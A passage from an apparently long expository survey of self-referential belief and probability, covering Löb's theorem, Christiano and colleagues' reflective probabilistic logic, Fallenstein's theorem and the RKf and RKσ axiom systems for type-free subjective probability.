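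1. Suppose there is an endless path, and let p be an ordinary fact, such as rain, that fails in the worlds on the path and holds everywhere else.
2. Then B⁺p → p is true in every world. Off the path, p is true. On the path, p fails in the next world, so B⁺p is false.
3. Since B⁺p → p is true everywhere, B⁺(B⁺p → p) is true everywhere too.
4. By Löb's theorem, B⁺p is true everywhere. But step 2 showed that it is false on the path.

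Stern quotes the stronger conclusion that Halbach and colleagues drew, that "all limitative results can be derived from Löb's theorem".

The theorem explains what Thomason's agent did wrong. An agent knows what it believes if access is transitive, meaning that any world reachable in two steps is also reachable in one. If every path also ends, then every world with access to any world has access to a dead end, where the agent believes that 0 = 1. So an agent that knows what it believes can believe that its beliefs are consistent only if they are inconsistent. It can believe all sentences of the form "if I believe φ, then φ" only at a dead end.

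The worlds can also represent days. An agent that believes each day exactly what was true the day before is logically possible if there was a first day, but one that believes each day exactly what will be true the next day is impossible if the days never end. No real agent could have such complete beliefs, so this result does not rule out all trust in a later self. But it does show that looking ahead along an endless future is harder than looking back, even for an agent with unlimited reasoning power.

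### Several modules

Two modules can cause a paradox together even when neither could alone. Suppose there are two worlds, and module 1 has access only from the first to the second, while module 2 has access only from the second to the first. Each module's paths end after one step, but the combined path returns to its start, so "module 1 does not believe that module 2 believes this sentence" is a liar sentence in the first world. Laan (2025) proves a version of the characterisation theorem for several predicates at once in *Modal syntactic predicates and their semantics*.

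*Self-referential theories* (Alexander 2020) treats modules as theories and shows how far they can affirm one another's truth in arithmetic. A theory affirms another's truth one sentence at a time, using an operator. Under mild conditions, no true theory can both affirm its own truth and identify its own code, the program that lists its theorems. But if the theories stand in a computable order with no infinite descending chain, there are two ways to make them all true. Either each theory can identify every theory's code, including its own, but affirm the truth of only those below it, or each can affirm its own truth and that of those below it, but identify only the codes of those below it. An AI system that has read its own source code is in the first situation, so it can affirm the truth of simpler modules but not its own.

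The restricted predicates and the possible-worlds predicates are consistent, and they are ω-consistent over true arithmetic. The T-schema restrictions keep naive reflection and compositionality only for permitted sentences, and Perlis's schema changes both for negation. Possible-worlds belief is compositional for "and" and "all" but not for "not" and "or". It satisfies necessitation instead of naive reflection.

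## Christiano's reflective probability: accurate to any margin, never exact

An agent that can only believe a sentence or not believe it runs into trouble either way with "I do not believe this sentence". Credences give it more options. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász circulated a draft called *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. They proved that an agent can have coherent credences in every sentence of its language, including sentences about those same credences, and can know each credence to within any margin of error, though it cannot know all of them exactly.

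The work came out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation that wanted a formal account of systems that reason about themselves. Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, says that Christiano brought the idea to a week-long workshop, where the four refuted one version after another. A day after the workshop was due to end, they found one that held up. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* gives their objection to theories with truth-value gaps, which is that nothing limits how many sentences fall into the gaps, and many useful sentences about self-reference do. The four thought little would be lost by using intermediate probabilities instead, since people already treat most meaningful claims as more or less probable.

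### From exact to approximate reflection

Let c(φ) be the agent's actual credence in φ. The agent's language needs a symbol P for its credences, so that it can consider claims such as P⌜φ⌝ < 0.7. Coherence alone does not connect c with P. A coherent agent could have c(φ) = 1 and be certain that P⌜φ⌝ = 0, which would make it completely wrong about its own credence in φ.

Exact reflection would connect them. It requires, for all rational numbers a and b:

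a < c(φ) < b if and only if c(a < P⌜φ⌝ < b) = 1

No coherent agent satisfies exact reflection. The counterexample is again δ, the sentence equivalent to P⌜δ⌝ < 1 ("my credence in this sentence is below 1"), to which such an agent could not assign any credence.

Christiano's principle keeps only one direction:

If a < c(φ) < b, then c(a < P⌜φ⌝ < b) = 1.

The numbers a and b may lie outside the range from 0 to 1, so a credence of exactly 1 lies strictly between 0.99 and 2. The agent is then certain that its credence exceeds 0.99. The same is true for every other number below 1, but the principle does not make the agent certain that its credence is 1.

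Abram Demski, who later co-wrote the post on infinitesimal truth values, objected in the comments on the announcement that a one-way principle might be nearly empty. Many theories of truth keep one half of the T-schema, and he asked what would stop an agent from satisfying this half by being certain of every claim of the form a < P⌜φ⌝ < b. Christiano replied that coherence rules this out, because the agent cannot be certain both that P⌜φ⌝ is below 0.5 and that it is above 0.5. He also pointed out that the principle already contains a version of the missing half:

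If c(a ≤ P⌜φ⌝ ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ c(φ) ≤ b.

To derive it, suppose c(φ) is below a. By the principle, the agent is certain that P⌜φ⌝ < a, so it gives "a ≤ P⌜φ⌝ ≤ b" credence 0. The same happens if c(φ) is above b. So if the agent gives positive credence to the claim that its credence in φ lies between a and b, endpoints included, the claim is true.

The two halves differ only in the endpoints. Demski concluded that the agent accepts slightly too many claims with < and slightly too few with ≤. Christiano agreed and thought this kept the halves from contradicting each other. He would have preferred exact statements but considered the loss small, since programmers already avoid testing whether two computed decimals are exactly equal.

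### "My credence in this is below 0.3"

Let α be equivalent to P⌜α⌝ < 0.3.

1. Suppose c(α) < 0.3. Then the agent is certain that P⌜α⌝ < 0.3, so it is certain of α, and c(α) = 1. This is a contradiction.
2. Suppose c(α) > 0.3. Then the agent is certain that P⌜α⌝ > 0.3, so it is certain that α is false, and c(α) = 0. This is also a contradiction.
3. So c(α) = 0.3.

The sentence α is equivalent to P⌜α⌝ < 0.3, and the agent's credence in α is 0.3. Under exact reflection, the agent would notice that this credence is not below 0.3 and conclude that α is false. Under the weaker principle, it is certain that the credence lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and within any narrower interval around 0.3, but it does not know whether it is below 0.3. Its credence that P⌜α⌝ is below 0.3 equals its credence in α, which is 0.3, and its credence that P⌜α⌝ is 0.3 or slightly more is 0.7.

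So the agent's uncertainty about α is the same as its uncertainty about a tiny error in its knowledge of itself. If the agent assumes that its credence in α is at least 0.3, it must conclude that α is certainly false, whereas self-trust would seem to require it to find α at least 30% likely.

The principle does not always determine a single credence. Let τ be a sentence equivalent to P⌜τ⌝ > 0.3, which resembles the truth-teller. If the agent's credence c(τ) is above 0.3, the agent is certain that τ is true, and if it is below 0.3, the agent is certain that τ is false. So c(τ) can be 0, 0.3 or 1, as Maurmann found in *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014).

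| Sentence | Possible credences | What the agent is certain of |
|---|---|---|
| "My credence in this is below 0.3" | 0.3 | Its credence is within any given margin of 0.3 |
| "My credence in this is above 0.3" | 0, 0.3 or 1 | Its credence is within any given margin of the actual value |
| "My credence in this is below 1" | 1 | Its credence is below 1 but above 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on |
| "My credence in this is 0" | 0 | Its credence is above 0 but below 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on |

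### The fixed-point proof

Solving for one sentence at a time does not show that a single credence function works for all sentences at once. The proof that such a function exists resembles the use of Brouwer's theorem in continuum-valued logic, but it needs a more general theorem by Shizuo Kakutani. Let T be the agent's background theory, such as PA.

1. Treat each credence function as a point with one coordinate between 0 and 1 for every sentence. Let A be the set of coherent credence functions that give every axiom of T credence 1.
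2. A has the shape that Kakutani's theorem requires. It is not empty, because one can take any model of T and give credence 1 to whatever is true in it. It is convex, because averaging two coherent functions gives a coherent function. It is also compact, which means here that every infinite sequence of its members has a subsequence that converges to a member of A. This holds because coherence consists of equations such as c(φ) = c(φ and ψ) + c(φ and not ψ), and equations survive limits.
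3. For each c in A, collect all the true facts of the form "c(φ) lies strictly between a and b", and write each one as the sentence a < P⌜φ⌝ < b. These sentences are the reflection constraints of c. Let F(c) be the set of all functions in A that give every one of them credence 1.
4. F(c) is never empty. Take a model of T and interpret P as c itself, which makes all the constraints true. F(c) is also convex, because averaging two functions that are certain of a sentence gives another that is certain of it.
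5. F has no sudden gaps. Suppose c₁, c₂, c₃, … converge to c, and d₁, d₂, d₃, … converge to d, with each dₙ in F(cₙ). If c(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so does cₙ(φ) for all large enough n. Those dₙ give a < P⌜φ⌝ < b credence 1, and therefore so does d. So d is in F(c).
6. By Kakutani's theorem, some c belongs to F(c). It is certain of all its own reflection constraints, as the principle requires.

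The inequalities are strict because of step 5. If c(φ) is exactly 0.3, nearby functions may give φ slightly more than 0.3, so the constraint P⌜φ⌝ ≤ 0.3 could hold for c but fail for every function in a sequence approaching c. Christiano reported that the group had tried closed intervals without success. Kakutani's original theorem covers only finitely many coordinates, so the proof uses a later extension to infinitely many.

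The sentence α shows why Brouwer's theorem is not enough. If c(α) is below 0.3, every function in F(c) gives α credence 1. If c(α) is above 0.3, every function in F(c) gives it credence 0. This jump from 1 to 0 rules out the continuous function that Brouwer's theorem requires. When c(α) is exactly 0.3, F(c) contains functions that give α every value from 0 to 1. On a graph, these values form a vertical line that joins the two pieces, and the diagonal crosses it at 0.3. Łukasiewicz logic had to exclude sentences that depend on a sharp threshold. This language can express them, but the agent has only approximate knowledge of where its credence lies relative to the threshold. Quantifiers cause no special difficulty in the proof, because each complete theory treats them classically.

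The same argument shows that c(τ) can be 0, 0.3 or 1. If we fix any one of these values in advance, steps 2 to 6 still work within the smaller set.

Readers of the first draft also found an error in the theorem's statement. It covered only sentences without P, and a commenter suspected that this made the theorem trivial, since credences of 0 and 1 would be enough. The proof covered the full language, so Christiano only had to correct the statement. Credences of 0 and 1 are not enough for the full language, since "my credence in this is below 0.5" must have credence 0.5. Benja Fallenstein, another MIRI researcher, then asked whether T may contain axioms that mention P. T can safely include induction over formulas with P, because the ordinary numbers satisfy it however one interprets P.

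### Why the proof gives no algorithm

Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but gives no way to find it. No other proof could supply a program that finds it, because no program can compute coherent credences. A coherent agent is certain of every theorem, so it already knows the output of every computation that finishes. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) therefore rejects coherent credences as a model of uncertainty about computations. *Logical Induction* (2016) traces this objection to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950, and replaces coherence with a computable process whose credences become coherent only in the limit.

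The function c is uncomputable. If a program could calculate c(φ) to any desired precision, we could run it on each sentence until the estimate ruled out either 0 or 1. This would sort all sentences into two groups, with every provable sentence in one and every refutable sentence in the other, and no program can do that for a consistent theory that contains arithmetic.

A weaker kind of computation is enough to produce coherent credences. A function is limit-computable if a program can produce a series of guesses that converge on each value, even if it never indicates how close they are. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) constructs limit-computable coherent credences by going through all sentences in order, adding each one that is consistent with those already accepted, and then mixing several complete theories built this way.

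Sam Eisenstat and a colleague found limit-computable credences that also satisfy Christiano's principle, in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*. In the original theorem, P is a new symbol with no definition. In their version, P is a formula of ordinary arithmetic that defines the function c itself, so T might prove something about the formula that contradicts the reflection constraints. They prevent this by building a search into the definition. The program looks for a proof in T that c does not have some finite pattern of values, and if it finds one, it gives c exactly that pattern. A consistent T therefore cannot rule out any finite pattern, and the fixed-point proof works.

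This trick limits how useful the result is to an agent, since the agent's theory can prove almost nothing about its own credences beyond what holds for coherent credences in general. Christiano was not worried, because he thought the agent could learn about its credences by observing them, as long as it didn't start with unshakable false beliefs about them. Strictly, that condition fails, because the agent is certain of δ, which is false.

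### Fallenstein's theorem

The agent's credence in δ has to be 1, since if it were lower, the agent would be certain that it was lower, and hence certain of δ. The principle then makes the agent certain of each of these claims:

P⌜δ⌝ > 0, P⌜δ⌝ > 1/2, P⌜δ⌝ > 2/3, P⌜δ⌝ > 3/4, …

For every n, the agent is certain that P⌜δ⌝ > 1 − 1/n. But it is also certain of δ, which is equivalent to P⌜δ⌝ < 1. Every ordinary number below 1 is at most 1 − 1/n for some n, so if the agent's theory treats P⌜δ⌝ as a number, the agent is also certain that one of these claims is false. Such credences are the counterpart of an ω-inconsistent theory.

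Fallenstein turned this observation into a theorem about complete theories. Any coherent c corresponds to a way of generating complete theories at random. The process goes through all sentences in order and adds each one with probability equal to the agent's credence in it given the sentences already chosen; otherwise it adds the negation. The finished theory contains φ with probability c(φ). A complete theory is *standard* if it contains all true arithmetic and its claims about P describe a function that gives each sentence a real number from 0 to 1. Fallenstein proved that any coherent c that satisfies Christiano's principle gives probability 0 to every set of standard theories.

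1. The agent is certain of δ, so the theories that contain P⌜δ⌝ < 1 have total probability 1.
2. For each n, the theories that lack P⌜δ⌝ > 1 − 1/n have total probability 0.
3. By countable additivity, the theories that lack at least one of these sentences also have total probability 0, because infinitely many zeros add up to 0. So with probability 1, a theory contains all of them together with P⌜δ⌝ < 1.
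4. No standard theory contains all of them, because no real number is below 1 and above every 1 − 1/n.

Step 3 uses countable additivity over sets of theories, which every coherent credence function has. This additivity does not extend to sentences about numbers. For each particular n, the agent gives credence 0 to "P⌜δ⌝ ≤ 1 − 1/n", but it gives credence 1 to the claim that this holds for some n.

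No single theory, standard or not, has positive probability either, by an argument that one commenter sketched. For any sentence φ with positive credence, let ψ be equivalent to "φ, and my credence in ψ is below p", where p is half of c(φ). By the reasoning used for α, c(ψ) must be p, so ψ divides the agent's credence in φ into two equal parts. The same construction can divide either part again, without end. An agent that satisfies the principle can therefore never narrow the possibilities down to a finite list.

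In the theories that do have weight, P⌜δ⌝ falls short of 1 by an infinitesimal, much like the truth values proposed for Restall's sentence. Fallenstein suggested imagining an agent that calculates increasingly accurate approximations to its ideal credences. Its credence in δ is below 1 at every stage but eventually passes every number below 1. The agent's beliefs about P describe a stage infinitely far along, and c gives the real number nearest to each value at that stage. Fallenstein offered this picture only as an intuition.

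### A finitely additive repair

Step 3 of the proof uses countable additivity. Without that assumption, one can keep the agent's credences and put all the weight on standard theories.

Let T₀ contain every sentence that belongs to all standard theories. True arithmetic with P interpreted as any credence function is a standard theory, so the fixed-point proof works for T₀. It gives a coherent credence function c that satisfies the principle and assigns probability 1 to every sentence in T₀. Define a measure μ on sets of standard theories by giving the set of those that contain φ the value c(φ). This is well defined, because if φ and ψ belong to exactly the same standard theories, then T₀ contains "φ if and only if ψ", so c(φ) = c(ψ). The measure is also finitely additive, because if no standard theory contains both φ and ψ, then c assigns probability 0 to "φ and ψ", so c(φ or ψ) = c(φ) + c(ψ).

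Every theory that counts now has the ordinary numbers and a genuine credence function, but the trouble with δ remains. In each standard theory that contains δ, P⌜δ⌝ is a real number below 1, so it is at most 1 − 1/n for some n. For any fixed n, the standard theories that contain δ and satisfy this bound have measure 0. Yet together, over all n, they make up all the standard theories that contain δ, which have measure 1. The same problem arises in a lottery with infinitely many tickets, where each ticket has probability 0 but it is certain that some ticket will win.

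The repair shows that the agent's credences do not force anyone to believe in infinitesimals, but it leaves those credences unchanged because μ takes its values from c. For each n, the agent remains certain that P⌜δ⌝ > 1 − 1/n, yet it is also certain that this inequality fails for some n. T₀ guarantees that the agent assigns credence 1 to every true sentence without P and 0 to every false one, so the agent never accepts every instance of an arithmetical law while rejecting the law. Such conflicts can arise only for sentences that involve its own credences.

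### The agent cannot believe the principle

The principle describes the agent from outside, and a designer might want the agent to believe it as well. The agent is certain of each individual constraint, such as 0.2 < P⌜φ⌝ < 0.4 when its credence in φ is 0.3. The general statement is different. If the agent believed that its credences were coherent and satisfied the principle, it could reason about δ as follows:

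1. P⌜δ⌝ is below 1. (The agent is certain of this.)
2. By the principle, my credence that P⌜δ⌝ is below 1 is therefore 1.
3. That claim is equivalent to δ, so by coherence P⌜δ⌝ = 1.

The agent is certain that line 3 is false, so it must give credence 0 to the claim that its credences are coherent and satisfy the principle. That claim is true, so the agent is certain of a falsehood about its own reliability. FS similarly refutes the statement that all its theorems are true, but differs in that the corresponding statement about this agent is correct.

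*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* proves a more general version of this result. It came out of an attempt to build an agent that would give its own reflection principle a small positive credence, then strengthen its self-knowledge by repeatedly conditioning on the principle. The plan fails because conditioning can never raise a credence of 0. The agent can satisfy the principle and be certain that it is coherent, or it can be certain of both its coherence and an internal version of the principle but fail to satisfy the principle itself. In the comments on that post, Christiano thought that allowing a small fixed error in the internal version would not help, but he asked someone to check his argument.

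A principle that avoids this obstacle requires the agent's credence in φ to equal its expected value of that credence. Later work showed that an agent with coherent credences can satisfy such a principle and be certain that it does. But the principle is much looser, since it allows an agent with credence 0.5 in φ to think that its credence is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8.

### Why Löb's theorem does not carry over

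The derived half of the principle should make a reader suspicious. If the agent gives any credence at all to "my credence in φ is at least a", then its credence in φ is at least a. This looks like the kind of self-trust that Löb's theorem forbids, and all three of Löb's conditions have counterparts here:

- If T proves φ, then c(φ) = 1.
- If c(φ) > a, then the agent is certain that P⌜φ⌝ > a.
- If the agent is nearly certain of φ → ψ and nearly certain of φ, then it is nearly certain of ψ, with an error no larger than the other two errors combined.

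Maurmann tried to prove a version of Löb's theorem from these conditions and found where the proof fails. Let θ be any sentence, such as "Santa Claus exists", and let L be a sentence equivalent to "if my credence in L is above 0, then my credence in θ is 1".

1. Suppose c(L) > 0. By the principle, the agent is certain that P⌜L⌝ > 0.
2. L and P⌜L⌝ > 0 together imply P⌜θ⌝ = 1, so the agent gives P⌜θ⌝ = 1 some positive credence.
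3. By the derived half of the principle, c(θ) = 1.

So if c(L) is above 0, then c(θ) is 1, which is what L claims about the agent's credences. At this point in Löb's proof, the theory proves that L is provable and then proves θ. The agent cannot take the corresponding step, because to verify L it would have to recognise that c(L) is exactly 0 or c(θ) is exactly 1, and the principle gives it certainty only about strict inequalities. If c(θ) is below 1, then c(L) is 0, even though L describes the agent's actual credences correctly. Changing > to ≥ in L does not make the argument work, because the first step needs a strict inequality and the last step needs a non-strict one.

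This explains how the agent can have a kind of self-trust that a proof-based theory cannot. But L also shows that a tiny error about a credence can make the agent completely wrong about a sentence. The agent's credence in L is 0, but it takes that credence to be infinitesimally above 0, so it is certain that a correct claim about its credences is false. Such small errors are harmless when a decision depends on whether a credence is roughly 0.3, but not when the agent has to bet on claims about exact values.

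### Too many admissible credence functions

Coherence and the principle leave many credence functions open, as the truth-teller τ already showed. In the comments on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Gary Drescher showed that this freedom can lead an agent to make a bad decision. Let γ be equivalent to "my credence in γ is below 0.1", so that c(γ) = 0.1. The agent has two options:

- Option A pays 10 if γ is false and nothing if γ is true.
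- Option B pays 5.

With a credence of 0.1 in γ, A is worth 9 and the agent should choose it. But suppose the agent judges each option by its credences conditional on choosing that option. Drescher described an admissible credence function that assigns probability 1 to the agent choosing B. According to the agent's beliefs about P, choosing A has an infinitesimal probability, and given that the agent chooses A, γ is more than 50% likely. A then appears to be worth less than 5, so the agent chooses B and confirms its prediction. Because it never tries A, it never observes anything that would correct the mistake.

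Fallenstein had encountered similar cases and tentatively concluded that the principle is too weak for agents that make decisions in this way. The principle doesn't constrain what an agent believes when it assumes something to which it gives credence 0. Strengthening it to cover such assumptions creates a different problem. To evaluate A, the agent has to imagine choosing A. If its credences in that imagined situation also had to satisfy the principle, they would still favour B, so the agent would not choose A there.

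Fallenstein suggested that the agent instead calculate the expected payoff of each option without assuming that it chooses that option. In Drescher's example this gives 9 for A and 5 for B. In a game between several such agents, each would choose a best response to what the others do, so the outcome would be a Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein expected every equilibrium of a game to correspond to some admissible credence function. If so, the equilibrium the agents reach would depend on which credence function the designer picked, and the principle does not specify which one to pick.

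Christiano's reflective credences are consistent, but they violate the counterpart of ω-consistency for sentences about the credences themselves. The credence in a sentence determines the credence in its negation, but the credences in two sentences don't determine the credence in their conjunction or disjunction. Christiano replaces naive reflection with the rule that if a sentence's credence lies in an open interval, the statement that it does has credence 1.

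## Classical axioms for a probability that applies to itself

Christiano and his co-authors began with one principle of self-knowledge and looked for credences that satisfy it. *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2024) starts from the ordinary laws of probability, written for a language with its own probability symbol, and finds that very few principles of self-knowledge can be added without contradiction. Its two systems are RKf, which requires only finite additivity, and RKσ, which requires countable additivity. RK stands for "reflexive Kolmogorov", after Andrei Kolmogorov, who published the standard axioms of probability in 1933.

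### The axioms

"Pr(φ) = a" means that the agent's credence in φ is a. Pr is a predicate of sentences, so the diagonal lemma applies to it. RKf starts from a theory of the rational numbers that contains PA, allows induction over formulas with Pr, and adds these axioms for all sentences φ and ψ:

- Every sentence has exactly one probability, and 0 ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ 1.
- Pr(¬φ) = 1 − Pr(φ).
- Pr(φ or ψ) = Pr(φ) + Pr(ψ) − Pr(φ and ψ).
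- Pr(φ) ≤ Pr(φ or ψ), and Pr(ψ) ≤ Pr(φ or ψ).
- If φ is purely mathematical, so that it does not mention Pr, then Pr(φ) = 1 exactly when φ holds.

RKf also has the rule of necessitation, which lets one infer Pr(φ) = 1 from a proof of φ. The rule covers sentences that mention Pr, including the axioms themselves, so the agent is certain that its own credences obey the laws of probability. Kolmogorov gave necessary truths probability 1, and Cieśliński and colleagues reason that the laws of rational credence are necessary, so whatever follows from them alone is necessary too. One can add an ordinary fact, such as "the coin landed heads", to RKf as a premise but not as an axiom, because necessitation would then make the agent certain of it.

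The axiom for "or" is not compositional, because it includes the probability of "φ and ψ". If φ and ψ each have probability ½, "φ or ψ" can have any probability from ½ to 1. The fourth axiom partly makes up for this by giving a lower limit.

Together the axioms imply that certainty carries over to logical consequences. Since φ → ψ means "¬φ or ψ", the axioms for "or" and "not" give

Pr(φ → ψ) = 1 − Pr(φ) + Pr(ψ) − Pr(¬φ and ψ).

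If the agent is certain of φ → ψ, so that Pr(φ → ψ) = 1, then Pr(ψ) = Pr(φ) + Pr(¬φ and ψ). The agent is therefore at least as confident of ψ as of φ.

RKσ uses the real numbers, because a sequence of rational numbers may have an irrational limit. It keeps the other axioms and adds countable additivity:

Pr(for some number x, φ(x)) = the limit of Pr(φ(0) or φ(1) or … or φ(n)) as n grows.

The published list for RKσ leaves out the axiom for negation, evidently by accident, since the proofs need it.

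### Countable additivity as a quantifier axiom

Suppose for a moment that every probability is 0 or 1, and read FS's "φ is true" as "Pr(φ) = 1". The axioms of RKσ then turn into those of FS:

- Pr(¬φ) is 1 exactly when Pr(φ) is 0, which is FS's axiom for "not".
- If Pr(φ) and Pr(ψ) are both 0, so is Pr(φ or ψ), and if either is 1, so is Pr(φ or ψ). This is FS's axiom for "or".
- The probabilities of "φ(0) or … or φ(n)" never fall as n grows. If they are all 0 or 1, their limit is 1 exactly when some φ(n) has probability 1. This is FS's axiom for "some".

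So countable additivity plays the same role for probability as the quantifier axiom does for truth. Cieśliński and colleagues use this translation to argue that RKσ interprets FS, and therefore proves at least as much arithmetic. Their sketch has a gap where it drops the assumption that probabilities are 0 or 1. It ignores all other values, but if Pr(φ) is ½, neither φ nor ¬φ has probability 1, and the translation of FS's axiom for "not" fails. The conclusion about arithmetic is still correct, because the arithmetical strength of FS comes from the finite levels of Tarski's hierarchy, and RKσ can prove, one level at a time, that every sentence in those levels has probability 0 or 1.

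The ω-inconsistency of RKσ does not depend on the translation either, because McGee's theorem applies directly. Besides necessitation, it needs three principles about "has probability 1". Distribution follows from the calculation above, and consistency from the axiom for "not". Generalisation comes from countable additivity:

1. Suppose that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on all have probability 1. Then each ¬φ(n) has probability 0.
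2. By finite additivity, "¬φ(0) or … or ¬φ(n)" has probability 0 for every n.
3. The limit of these probabilities is 0, so "for some x, ¬φ(x)" has probability 0.
4. So "for all x, φ(x)" has probability 1.

RKσ proves that the agent is certain of McGee's sentence γ, that it is certain of being certain, and so on for each finite number of steps, but it also proves that certainty fails at some step.

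RKσ is nevertheless consistent, and everything it proves about mathematics is correct. The proof uses the revision stages from FS, giving each sentence probability 1 at a stage if it belongs to the current set of truths and 0 if it does not. Cieśliński and colleagues still consider the ω-inconsistency almost as bad as a contradiction, and conclude that one should not trust RKσ. They point out that some philosophers of probability, beginning with Bruno de Finetti, rejected countable additivity long before anyone raised this problem. They also mention that one might keep countable additivity by giving probabilities only to grounded sentences, much as standard probability theory leaves some sets without a probability. That would mean giving up the type-free project for ungrounded sentences, which are the ones that make it difficult.

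### Why finite additivity is safe

RKf holds over the ordinary numbers for the same reason as FS without its quantifier axioms. One takes a complete consistent theory S that contains every theorem of RKf, and gives sentences in S probability 1 and all others probability 0. Cieśliński and colleagues build S by collecting the sentences that hold from some finite revision stage on, which include every theorem of RKf, and extending this collection to a complete consistent theory. Mathematical sentences have the same status at every stage, so S contains exactly the true ones, as RKf's axiom for mathematics requires. Countable additivity would also require S to contain an instance of every sentence "for some x, φ(x)" that it contains, which McGee's theorem rules out for any choice of S.

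The probabilities need not all be 0 or 1, because the average of two functions built this way also satisfies every axiom. If δ is again the sentence equivalent to Pr(δ) < 1, it alternates from stage to stage like the liar, so S may contain either δ or ¬δ. Averaging one function of each kind gives δ probability ½.

RKf also proves no mathematics beyond its background theory. The proof of this is different, because it has to consider non-standard models too. Cieśliński and colleagues translate any given proof in RKf into a hierarchy of finitely many truth predicates, each applying only to sentences of lower levels, with axioms for "not" and "or" but not for "all" or "some". They then remove the predicates from the top down:

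1. Take any model of the theory without the top predicate. The given proof is finite, so it involves only sentences up to some fixed size.
2. Collect the lower-level sentences up to that size that are true in the model. The theory can prove that this set is consistent.
3. Extend the set to a complete consistent theory, and let the top predicate apply to its members. Every line of the proof is then true in the model.

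So if the conclusion of the proof is purely mathematical, it is already true in every model of the background theory, and the background theory therefore proves it. A quantifier axiom would block the last step, since the complete theory need not satisfy that axiom. Because RKf proves no new mathematical theorems, it has no counterpart to FS's proof that PA is consistent.

As with Christiano's credences, an agent can be certain of every instance of a generalisation and also certain that the generalisation is false. In RKf this can happen only for generalisations that mention Pr, because the agent is certain of all mathematical truths. That certainty also makes its credences uncomputable.

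### Certainty about one's own certainties

It seems harmless to require an agent that is certain of something to be certain that it is certain:

If Pr(φ) = 1, then Pr(Pr(φ) = 1) = 1.

Adding this to RKf as an axiom leads to a contradiction:

1. δ ↔ Pr(δ) < 1 (diagonal lemma)
2. Pr(Pr(δ) = 1 → ¬δ) = 1 (necessitation, applied to a consequence of 1)
3. If Pr(Pr(δ) = 1) = 1, then Pr(¬δ) = 1 (from 2, because certainty carries over to consequences)
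4. If Pr(δ) = 1, then Pr(Pr(δ) = 1) = 1 (the new axiom)
5. If Pr(δ) = 1, then Pr(¬δ) = 1 (from 3 and 4)
6. Pr(δ) < 1 (from 5, since δ and ¬δ cannot both have probability 1)
7. δ (from 1 and 6)
8. Pr(δ) = 1 (necessitation, applied to 7)

Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other.

The axiom that an agent is certain of its own doubts is inconsistent with RKf for a similar reason. With this axiom, RKf proves that the agent has credence 1 in δ, as Christiano's agent does. By necessitation the agent is certain that Pr(δ) = 1, and hence that δ is false, which contradicts its credence of 1 in δ. The converse axiom, that an agent certain that it doubts φ does doubt φ, is also inconsistent with RKf.

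| Principle | In symbols | Consistent as an axiom? |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty about one's certainties | If Pr(φ) = 1, then Pr(Pr(φ) = 1) = 1 | no |
| Certainty about one's doubts | If Pr(φ) < 1, then Pr(Pr(φ) < 1) = 1 | no |
| Being right when certain of a doubt | If Pr(Pr(φ) < 1) = 1, then Pr(φ) < 1 | no |
| Being right when certain of a certainty | If Pr(Pr(φ) = 1) = 1, then Pr(φ) = 1 | yes |

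An agent based on RKf can thus hold as a law that if it is certain that it is certain of φ, then it is certain of φ. Cieśliński and colleagues note that the other results fit the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view, which he argued for on different grounds, that we are not always in a position to know our own states of mind.

### True in a model but not an axiom

Line 8 of the proof applies necessitation to a conclusion drawn from the introspection principle. This step is legitimate only if the principle is an axiom, in which case the agent must be certain of it. Cieśliński and colleagues stress that their result leaves open whether the principle can be true of an agent that is not certain of it.

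It can, and the revision stages give an example. The agent gives credence 1 to every sentence that holds from some finite stage on, then goes through the other sentences in order. Whenever a combination of truth values for the earlier sentences leaves the next one undecided, the agent divides that combination's credence equally between the next sentence and its negation. The agent is then certain of exactly the sentences that hold from some finite stage on. If φ is one of them, "Pr(φ) = 1" holds from one stage later, so an agent that is certain of φ is also certain that it is certain of φ. All the axioms of RKf hold too. The agent has an intermediate credence in δ, whose truth value never settles. It is not certain of the introspection principle, because the principle fails for δ at every other stage.

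Christiano's credences show that an agent can always be certain of its doubts. If the agent's credence in φ is below 1, his principle makes the agent certain that it is below 1, because the principle applies to strict inequalities. His fixed-point proof also works with the theorems of RKf as the agent's background theory, provided that Pr may take real values, so the same agent can also obey all of RKf's other axioms. But no agent can be certain of all its certainties and all its doubts, because the principle for certainties requires its credence in δ to be below 1 and the principle for doubts requires that credence to be exactly 1.

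A designer inspecting such an agent from outside could therefore correctly describe it as introspective in one of these ways, but the agent could not adopt that description as a law about itself and reason from it with certainty.

### "Whatever I prove has probability 1"

RKf proves Pr(φ) = 1 for each of its theorems φ, but no consistent extension of RKf proves the general principle "if φ is provable in this system, then Pr(φ) = 1" about itself. This holds even though the principle looks weaker than the one Löb's theorem rules out, "if φ is provable in this system, then φ", since the agent can be certain of falsehoods. Cieśliński and colleagues prove the result with a self-referential sentence, though 0 = 1 is enough. Any extension of RKf proves that Pr(0 = 1) is not 1. If it also proved the general principle, it would prove that 0 = 1 is not provable in it. It would then have proved its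 own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent.

They leave open whether a system could consistently prove a conditional version, which says that φ has probability 1 given that it is provable here, as long as "φ is provable here" has a probability above 0. The axioms of RKf show that it could not. The sentence 0 = 1 has probability 0 whatever one assumes, so the conditional version can hold only if "0 = 1 is provable here" has probability 0. That is a sentence of arithmetic, and the agent gives probability 0 only to false sentences of arithmetic. The system can therefore infer that 0 = 1 is not provable, and so again proves its own consistency.

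A stronger system can state the endorsement for RKf, just as a stronger theory can prove that PA is sound. The principle is so strong when applied to itself because the agent is certain about mathematics, and that certainty turns claims about probability back into claims about what is true.

### Credence in φ, given one's credence in φ

Let Pr(φ | ψ) be the probability of φ given ψ, defined as Pr(φ and ψ) divided by Pr(ψ). An agent that trusts its own credences would seem to satisfy this rule:

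If Pr(Pr(φ) = a) > 0, then Pr(φ | Pr(φ) = a) = a.

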